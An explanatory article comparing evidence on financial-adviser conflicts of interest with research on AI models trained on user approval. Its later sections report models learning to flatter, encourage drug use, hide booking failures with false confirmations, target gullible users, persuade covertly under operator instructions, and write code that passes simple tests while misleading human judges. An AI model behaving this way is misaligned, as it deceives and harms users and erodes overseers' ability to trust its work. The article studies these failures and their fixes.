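Two studies of annuities examined what happens when brokers have to meet the higher standard. An annuity is a contract in which an insurer takes a customer's savings and can later pay them back as income. The return on a variable annuity depends on the funds the customer chooses, while a fixed index annuity pays a return linked to a market index, with protection against losses.

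Only some American states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers. Bhattacharya (not the one who led the Hong Kong audit), Illanes and Padi compared one large financial company's sales across states. Reuter and Schoar report that customers in states with the duty bought more fixed index annuities and earned 0.25 percentage points more a year, adjusted for risk, or $250 a year on a $100,000 annuity.

In counties near a state border, there were 16% fewer brokers on the side with the duty, but people there bought as many annuities as people on the other side. So some sellers seem to have left or never started, without making annuities harder to buy. The duty may have driven out the worse sellers or led the remaining ones to give better advice, and the sales figures alone don't show which. Customers are better off either way, but the difference matters to a regulator, because driving out bad sellers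 does little where nearly all the sellers are bad.

Egan, Ge and Tang studied a rule that the US Department of Labor proposed in 2015 and issued in 2016. It would have imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers who advised people about retirement savings. An appeals court struck it down in March 2018, but by then companies had begun to change how they sold annuities. The market share of fixed index annuities rose from 27% to 47%, and buyers' risk-adjusted returns increased sharply.

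A change over a few years can have many causes, including conditions in financial markets. Comparing states avoids this problem, although states that adopt a fiduciary duty may differ in other ways. Both studies found a shift towards the same kind of annuity, which makes it more likely that the duty caused it. Neither study provides much evidence about products whose quality is harder to compare.

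A duty also leaves commissions in place unless the law bans them. Many American firms are registered as both brokers and investment advisers. Boyson found that moving clients from brokerage to advisory accounts at such firms created new conflicts of interest, even though the duty applied to the advisory accounts. Regulators fined many of these firms for collecting commissions on funds in accounts where clients were already paying a percentage of their assets for advice.

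A duty also does not correct an adviser who sincerely believes in expensive funds. Reuter and Schoar warn that rules against conflicts of interest could even raise the share of advisers with mistaken beliefs, if those who had knowingly sold bad products left and the believers stayed. But the rules could instead lower that share, since commissions help believers in expensive funds earn a living. Studying the thousands of advisers who left the British profession would be a good way to find out which happened.

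### Who checks

On January 1, 2012, most mid-sized American investment advisers moved from federal supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state supervision. They still owed their clients the same fiduciary duty and only the supervisor changed, so the move is unusually good evidence about supervision.

Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar compared these advisers with others who remained under the SEC. The annual rate of complaints against those who moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the rest, an increase of 30 to 40% on the average rate of about 1%. Most of the extra complaints alleged a breach of fiduciary duty.

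Complaints probably rose because some advisers became less careful when they were less likely to be caught. If clients had simply found state regulators easier to approach, we would expect the largest increase in states with well-funded regulators, but it occurred in states whose regulators had fewer resources. This explanation agrees with the mis-selling model, in which better detection makes honest advice cheaper to obtain, and with what happened at Wells Fargo, where written rules already banned most of what employees did.

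Another option is to publish advisers' records so that clients can do some of the checking. American investment advisers must file a form listing past violations and conflicts of interest. Dimmock and Gerken used these forms to predict fraud. The 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk accounted for 29% of the fraud cases and more than 40% of the money lost.

Few investors could make such a prediction. Reuter and Schoar point out that no company turns the forms into simple ratings, as Morningstar does for funds, so it is unclear how much clients benefit from them. Employers and regulators can use the records more easily, and may need to consider an adviser's colleagues as well. In a study of 477 mergers between advisory firms, advisers whose branch gained colleagues with above-average records of misconduct were 37% more likely to commit misconduct themselves. A separate study concluded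 that investors would also benefit from seeing the records of a broker's coworkers.

Clawbacks, in which an employer reclaims pay after discovering misconduct, provide less evidence. Wells Fargo reclaimed pay while it was also changing its goals, bonuses and controls, so nobody can tell how much the clawbacks helped.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States has returned to its older rule on retirement advice. In 2024, the Department of Labor tried again to extend the fiduciary duty, but two federal courts in Texas suspended the new rule that July and later struck it down. On March 18, 2026, the department removed the rule from the federal code and restored a five-part test from 1975 (US Department of Labor, 2026). The change took effect on April 20, according to IFEBP's *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026). The department says it has no current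 plans for another rule.

Under the restored test, an adviser owes the duty only if they regularly give investment advice that is based on the client's needs and that both sides agree will be the primary basis for investment decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*. A salesperson who meets a retiring worker once and recommends putting all their savings into an annuity may owe no fiduciary duty under federal retirement law. The department argued that the 2024 rule had wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of trust with the customer. Annuity buyers still have some protection, because all 50 states have adopted standards for annuity sales.

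European Union negotiators agreed on new investor-protection rules in December 2025, but left out a ban on commissions that the EU's executive had proposed. Mitra (2026) reported in *Member states split over EU retail strategy* that member states were still divided in June. On November 12, 2026, the European Parliament unexpectedly rejected the agreement by 300 votes to 286, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*.

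Members of parliament had conflicting objections. The German Social Democrat René Repasi complained that the rules would have overloaded consumers with information and that the ban was missing. The conservative Markus Ferber objected to more layers of regulation. The proposal is now with the Council, which represents the member states, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, the parliament's research service. In a separate vote, the parliament approved clearer information sheets about the risks, returns and costs of investments. For now, the EU has therefore agreed on more disclosure but not on further limits on what advisers can earn from a sale.

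Britain's latest reform is mainly about access to financial guidance. In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority set out rules for "targeted support", to begin in April 2026. Firms can use it to suggest a product or action to a group of people in similar circumstances, without the cost of a full personal recommendation. This could help people who cannot afford an adviser, but a firm that sells its own products may still favour them, as the Swiss banks did.

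### The reforms compared

| Reform | Study design | Effect | Side effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2010: disclosure of commissions on unit-linked plans | Undercover visits before and after | 19 points fewer recommendations of these plans | Agents switched to whole life insurance | Fairly strong for the switch; says little about disclosure for all products |
| Britain, 2012: commission ban and higher qualifications | Numbers of advisers and early surveys | Effect on the quality of personal advice unclear | About 9,000 fewer advisers; modest loss of access | Weak, because two changes came together |
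| Britain, 2014: ban on payments from funds to platforms | Recommendations and fees before and after | Better recommendations; fees at least 0.26 points lower | None reported | Fairly strong, but not about personal advice |
| Switzerland: court ban on keeping payments from fund companies | Some banks affected, others not | Lower returns for clients | Banks favored their own products | Moderate |
| India, 2009: ban on entry fees for funds | Funds with high and low fees compared | No detectable change in sales between them | Possibly other commissions instead | Weak |
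| Australia, 2013: commission ban, fee statements and renewal every two years | Clients who left and clients who stayed | Sophisticated clients left when they saw the fees | Inattentive clients lost their advisers | Moderate for who left; weak for the ban itself |
| Israel, 2013: lower commissions on share funds | Share funds compared with other funds | Fees fell by the full amount of the cut | None reported | Fairly strong, but the advisers were not paid by sales |
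| Spain, 2018: equal shares of fund fees for advisers | The same clients and advisers before and after | Estimated losses fell by a fifth to a half | Smaller conflicts remained | Strong for the effect of pay, from one firm |
| Germany, 2009: optional yearly fee | 699 clients who switched and similar clients who did not | More trust in the advice and better portfolios | None reported | Weak as a test of reform, since clients chose to switch and the advice did not change |
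| US states: fiduciary duty for brokers | States with and without the duty | Returns 0.25 points a year higher | 16% fewer brokers near borders, but no fewer sales | Fairly strong for annuities |
| US, 2016: national fiduciary rule, later struck down | Annuity sales before and after | More fixed index annuities and higher returns | Effect on access unclear | Moderate |
| US, 2012: supervision moved from the SEC to the states | Advisers who moved and advisers who did not | Complaints rose by 30 to 40% | Worst where regulators had fewer resources | Fairly strong |
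| US: public records of violations | Past records used to predict fraud | Avoiding the riskiest 5% of firms would avoid 29% of cases | Few clients can use the records | Strong for prediction; weak for protecting clients |

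## Experiments that train language models on approval

Researchers can copy a language model, train the copy to win people's approval, and compare its answers with the original's. This is close to rerunning a group of advisers' careers under a different pay plan, which nobody can do. Williams and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with ratings from simulated users.

### Four kinds of conversation

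The researchers started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and they repeated the rating and updated the model until the ratings stopped rising. No opening message appeared twice, so the model could not succeed by memorizing answers.

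| Setting | What the user brings | What training produced | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful urge, such as drug use, gambling or theft | Encouragement, sometimes with practical tips | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | A request for a table, room, flight or ticket, but the booking tool fails | False confirmations and other ways of hiding the failure | 2.9 | 8.3 |
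| Advice | Doubts about whether to do something harmful | Answers that leave out the risks | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | A question that gives away the user's own opinion | Strong agreement, even with extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

One simulated user was a chef who had promised to stay clean after an overdose. He was thinking of taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called this a great idea. It also told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medication would hardly matter. In the booking setting, users could not see that the tool had failed, so they gave good ratings to a false confirmation and poor ratings to an honest report of the error. If they had given their ratings after going to the restaurant, they would have known the confirmation was false.

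Before training, the model almost never behaved like this, except sometimes in the advice setting. The training method could only reinforce answers the model happened to produce, so the researchers were surprised that harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. After training only on the advice conversations, the model also lied about bookings, and its average rating on bookings rose from 2.9 to 7.7. The researchers found similar harm with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

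### How a small preference grows

The mathematics of standard RLHF helps to explain how rare flattery can become normal. Training aims for a high average reward, minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the original. β is therefore the strength of the pull towards the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If all flattering answers earn one reward and all honest answers another, the rescaling cancels out:

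new odds of flattery = old odds of flattery × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose 10% of the original model's answers are flattering, or odds of 1 to 9. With a reward gap of 1 and β of 0.2, training multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. The new odds are about 16.5 to 1, so about 94% of the trained model's answers are flattering.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier, a gap of 1 means that raters prefer the flattering answer only 73% of the time. Every case in the table starts from 10% flattery.

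| Raters prefer the flattering answer | Reward gap | Flattery after training, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | −0.2 | 8% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 12% | 23% | 86% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 15% | 58% | Over 99% |
| 73% | 1 | 23% | 94% | Over 99% |

With strong optimization, even a slight preference for honesty nearly eliminates flattery, so it matters a great deal which side of 50% the raters are on. The final share of flattering answers also depends on the starting share. If only 0.1% of the original answers were flattering, a gap of 1 and a β of 0.2 would raise the share to about 13%.

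In practice, answers of the same kind can get different rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when a user states a false belief and the model can agree or correct it. In this analysis, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and when β is small, the few best-scoring answers dominate the average. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5% score 2. Corrections then have the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.1. If the original model agrees 10% of the time, training with β of 2 lowers that share to about 9%. With β of 0.2, the share rises to about 91%, nearly all of it answers like the few that scored 2, and a developer who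 compared only average rewards would not expect this increase.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others.

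The researchers trace the reward gap to how raters choose between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. Raters might reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. If so, ratings from users are worse than ratings from independent raters.

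Human preferences for agreement may be fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In one that the AI company Anthropic gathered from paid raters, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two were equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was 10.6 points in that collection, 8.6 points in votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in a collection designed to represent diverse values. It was often largest where agreeing was appropriate because the user was right.

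This is good evidence against the idea that people simply want flattery. But a weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Suppose a reward model gave every agreeable answer an advantage of about 0.35, which would match the choices of Anthropic's raters. With β of 0.2, training would raise the share of agreeable answers from 10% to about 40%. A better reward model would learn that raters like agreement mainly when the user is right, so agreement with mistaken users would increase less. How finely the reward model distinguishes these cases may matter as much as the raters' opinions. On mistaken moral claims, though, Chatbot Arena's users preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 points.

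### When only a few users reward bad advice

Many people in a therapy-like conversation would rate a hard truth above encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings when the model supported their harmful urges, while the others gave good ratings for sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, as a chatbot with a memory feature would. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

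Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behavior in them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers tested it on two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model suggested looking for the causes of his anger when he was described in the notes as open to feedback, but told him to yell more often when he was described as believing the chatbot was infallible. This training raised the average rating from 4.3 to 6.5 among gameable users and from 6.8 to 7.1 among the rest, so a company that watched only its ratings would have seen an improvement in both groups.

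The Hong Kong advisers may have given worse advice to clients they thought less knowledgeable, but the model needed only a clue to which users would reward it, even one unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another, there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell the users apart only by their replies. About 75% of conversations with gameable users were still harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

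The researchers may have made targeting easier by counting only the top sixteenth of conversations, about 6%, as thumbs up. If the gameable users, who made up 2% of all users, gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied up to a third of the positive examples. Something similar could happen in a real product if few people click the rating buttons and gameable users click them more often than others.

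*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model cannot tell which kind of user it is talking to. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to comfort simulated users and rewarded it based on the user's emotional state at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was to blame. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

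The original model excused 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training with no validation-seeking users hardly changed this figure. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised the figure by 3 to 4 points, so when half the users sought validation, the model excused about half of the at-fault posters.

Training made the models more lenient toward both people who were at fault and people who were not, but the models still distinguished between the two groups. Asking for honesty barely helped. Among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, the share it excused rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 among those who did not ask.

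The result changed when the researchers stated each user's goal during training. The model then excused at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with those who had other goals. Williams and colleagues found much the same targeting. Deleting a chatbot's memory of its users would make such targeting harder, but the ratings of people who want validation would still affect the answers everyone else gets, including people who want the truth.

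Zhang and colleagues also tested six publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six models excused them more often than the original models had before that training. This is weaker evidence, because the developers had also changed the data and training methods. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

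### Fixes that failed or moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from two standard safety datasets. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behavior fell only slightly, but the model did better on public tests. On one test of toxic language, the chance of at least one toxic completion per prompt was 12% for the original model and 4% for the model trained with extra safety data in the therapy setting. The latter model still encouraged harmful urges in that setting.

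The tests missed the harm because they contained none of the clues that triggered it. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with standard tests of sycophancy and empathy. One of these counted a warm answer as validating even if it also told the poster plainly what they had done wrong.

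Williams and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the ticket system failed for a user who wanted to see *Swan Lake* but feared it might be slow, the model agreed that the pace might not suit everyone and asked about other ballets. It never mentioned the error, although the filter had explicit instructions to treat hiding an error from the user as deception. The Indian insurance agents changed tactics in a similar way after the disclosure rule.

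In the therapy and politics settings, by contrast, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. This is probably because the slightly worse of the remaining borderline conversations still earned better ratings, and the model took that pattern further than any example it had trained on. If so, removing every clearly harmful example is not enough, because the ratings of acceptable ones can still train the model toward harm.

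Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. When a user states a false belief, the developer would subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees. To find the right penalty, the developer would take the two averages described above, divide the one for agreeing answers by the one for corrections, and multiply the natural logarithm of the result by β. If this gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the simple example with a gap of 1, the penalty is also 1, which cancels the gap and keeps the share of flattery at 10%. In the example where a few agreeing answers score 2, the penalty is about 0.9, even though corrections have the higher average reward.

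They prove that this penalty keeps agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. It does not reduce flattery already present before training. It also requires software that detects both false beliefs and agreement with them, and training may produce answers that such software misclassifies. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. Zhang and colleagues did train with penalties of their own design, but the results varied between runs. One version stopped the model from excusing at-fault posters in one run, partly worked in another and failed in a third.

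Another option is to replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this can reintroduce sycophancy. They searched for desirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, that led an AI judge to favor sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model with judging criteria that emphasized these values and compared it with one whose criteria played them down. The first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. This effect is modest, especially since the researchers chose values that were likely to increase sycophancy. Values chosen at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

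### Harmful advice with kind reasons

Williams and colleagues also took a model trained in the therapy setting with 10% gameable users and had it write out its reasoning before it answered. They told it to keep asking itself why it wanted to achieve its goals. One gameable user was thinking of taking methamphetamine to stay awake at work. The model wrote that the drug was the key to helping him feel worthy and hopeful, and it wrote a plan to avoid mentioning the harm. For a version of the same man whose notes suggested he was open to change, the plan was to warn him about relapsing.

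The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. In a more extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The model reasoned that the doctors were wrong. It rarely wrote openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses.

These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. Still, they suggest that checking for bad intentions could miss manipulation, as it would have with the Canadian advisers who believed in their own advice.

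### Training for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for beating a competitor, which is closer to a salesperson's commission than the user approval rewarded in the earlier experiments. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

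The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Increases like the one in disinformation are so large partly because the starting rates were low. The table gives the share of texts in which another model, GPT-4o, found each problem before and after training with the more successful of two methods.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
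|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 188.6% increase in disinformation in posts was Qwen's, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell. When the researchers repeated the experiment with users defined by traits such as age and income instead of a life story, misleading product claims and populist rhetoric still increased. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

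Competing for approval therefore made these models somewhat less honest, but far less harmful than the therapy model. One likely reason is that the simulated customers did not particularly reward lies. A model could win them over with a livelier pitch, whereas in the booking setting the honest answer nearly always got a poor rating.

### Are simulated users too easy to fool?

The main objection to nearly all of these experiments is that the users were language models following instructions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action in the advice setting always enjoyed it. A real diner finds out there is no table, and a real patient who skips a transplant drug may become ill. El and Zou also note that real people can check claims against other sources and punish fabrication, which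 might reduce the harm.

Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion does not require typical users to behave like this, since 2% of users were enough. This is a good answer for the therapy setting, where a few people in a hundred could plausibly reward encouragement of a bad habit. It is weaker for the advice setting, because few harmful actions reliably make people happy for long.

Experiments with real people give some support to the simulations. The chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on simulated customers' immediate ratings also left real shoppers worse off than the one trained on delayed ratings did. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained on simulated customers. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, about the same advantage as with simulated customers.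 But this is weak evidence about deception, because only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained misleading claims. Even if those pitches had always won, they could explain little more than one of the six percentage points above 50%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested more directly whether models deceive real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They used models of human preferences to reward the question-answering model, and rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, similar to the checks people had made in a pilot study. The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgments.

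| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, human ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct than before, but people approved of them more often and became worse at judging them. Each question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. The researchers also tried a method that had detected deliberately planted deception in another model almost perfectly,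 but here it did no better than chance.

The participants had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words, or ten minutes to check a program, and more time would probably have helped. But few chatbot users spend even three minutes checking an answer, and nobody pays them to be right. Wen and colleagues studied mistakes by people who wanted the correct answer, so their results support the simulations of hidden errors, such as the booking setting, more than the simulations of users who want encouragement.

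None of these experiments repeatedly trained a model on real users' ratings while measuring the effects on those users. Williams and colleagues did not attempt this because of the cost and the possibility that their settings could have harmed people. Chatbot companies already have the ratings and users that such an experiment would need.

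## Tests of AI assistants in use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a model it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had noticed a problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

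In training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes rate more agreeable answers higher.

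A made-up example shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. The honest answer leads by 0.4 points if the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points if they make up 40%. Strong optimization can make flattery the usual answer even when its lead is that small.

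OpenAI has not published the real weights or said how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely cause but not the only possible one. The ratings also may not have been entirely new. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company generally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models, and attributes the update's problems to too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, however, thought the added reward was the first of its kind. In a comment quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

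OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of feedback used to train the model, and a model trained to win thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. The results of the company's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. Wells Fargo's chief executive was similarly reassured by customer surveys.

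Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement. It also planned to base training more heavily on long-term satisfaction. This would help if people come to dislike flattery over time, but it would still reward how satisfied users are instead of how much they benefit.

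Complaints continued after the withdrawal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything and gave illness statistics without question. Other users, often isolated or dealing with trauma, valued the affirmation. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common sycophancy was. Users' memories also conflict with OpenAI's account. One user, for example, remembered the April version as objective and the later ones as sycophantic.

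### Flattery in 11 models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models included GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini, Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The researchers counted how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding answers that took no clear position.

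| What the user described | Number of cases | Human endorsement | Average endorsement by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal question asking for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than humans |
| A quarrel in which a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| A harmful act, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | Not compared | 47% |

The "48% more" in the first row probably means percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. In that case, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions. If it means a relative increase, they endorsed about 58%.

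The researchers then studied how such answers affect people. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans each talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own past. The chatbot took the side of some participants and disapproved of what the others had done.

Participants whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right than the others did, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the answers about half a point higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who received flattering answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

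In the other two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read one answer. A warm, humanlike style affected their judgement no more than a neutral one did. When told that the answer came from an AI instead of a person, they trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair".

For a company that trains on ratings, the higher quality scores are the most worrying result, because people would have given the better rating to the flattering answers that made them less likely to repair a relationship. Counting how often users come back would not solve the problem, since flattery also made people more willing to return. The experiments involved no model training, so they do not show that ratings caused the flattery in the 11 models.

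The experiments also compared agreement with disapproval, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with a neutral one did. The two studies measured slightly different outcomes, but this result suggests that flattery alone may do less harm than the *Science* figures imply.

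The evidence that people like flattery is stronger. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

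In a separate study, 1,364 people used either one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks or no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with real people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If this pattern holds beyond three weeks, OpenAI's plan to reward longer-term satisfaction would still favor flattery.

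Developers can reduce flattery. Cheng's team found that having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical (Stanford University, 2026).

### When the operator wants a sale

A model that learned flattery from ratings will flatter users without being told to. An assistant's operator, the company that runs it, can later add a different bias through instructions that users normally don't see. The most direct way to separate the two causes is to keep the model the same and change only the instructions. Researchers who sent undercover clients to human advisers could not run a similar test because they had no control over the advisers' pay.

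*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 people who were choosing an e-book to keep. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

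| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

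The second and third rows differ only in the operator's instruction, so the instruction caused the increase from 26.8% to 61.2%. The same models served both groups, so ratings cannot explain the increase. The five models did not differ significantly from one another. The labels lowered the share by less than 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the experiments on human advisers, in which clients who knew about a conflict of interest often followed the advice anyway.

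Participants rated the chatbots above the search engine, including the chatbots that steered them toward sponsored books, so users' ratings would not have exposed the steering. But the study shows influence more clearly than harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar.

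### Flights at twice the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the harm more clearly because the sponsored product was plainly worse value. The study tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favor certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

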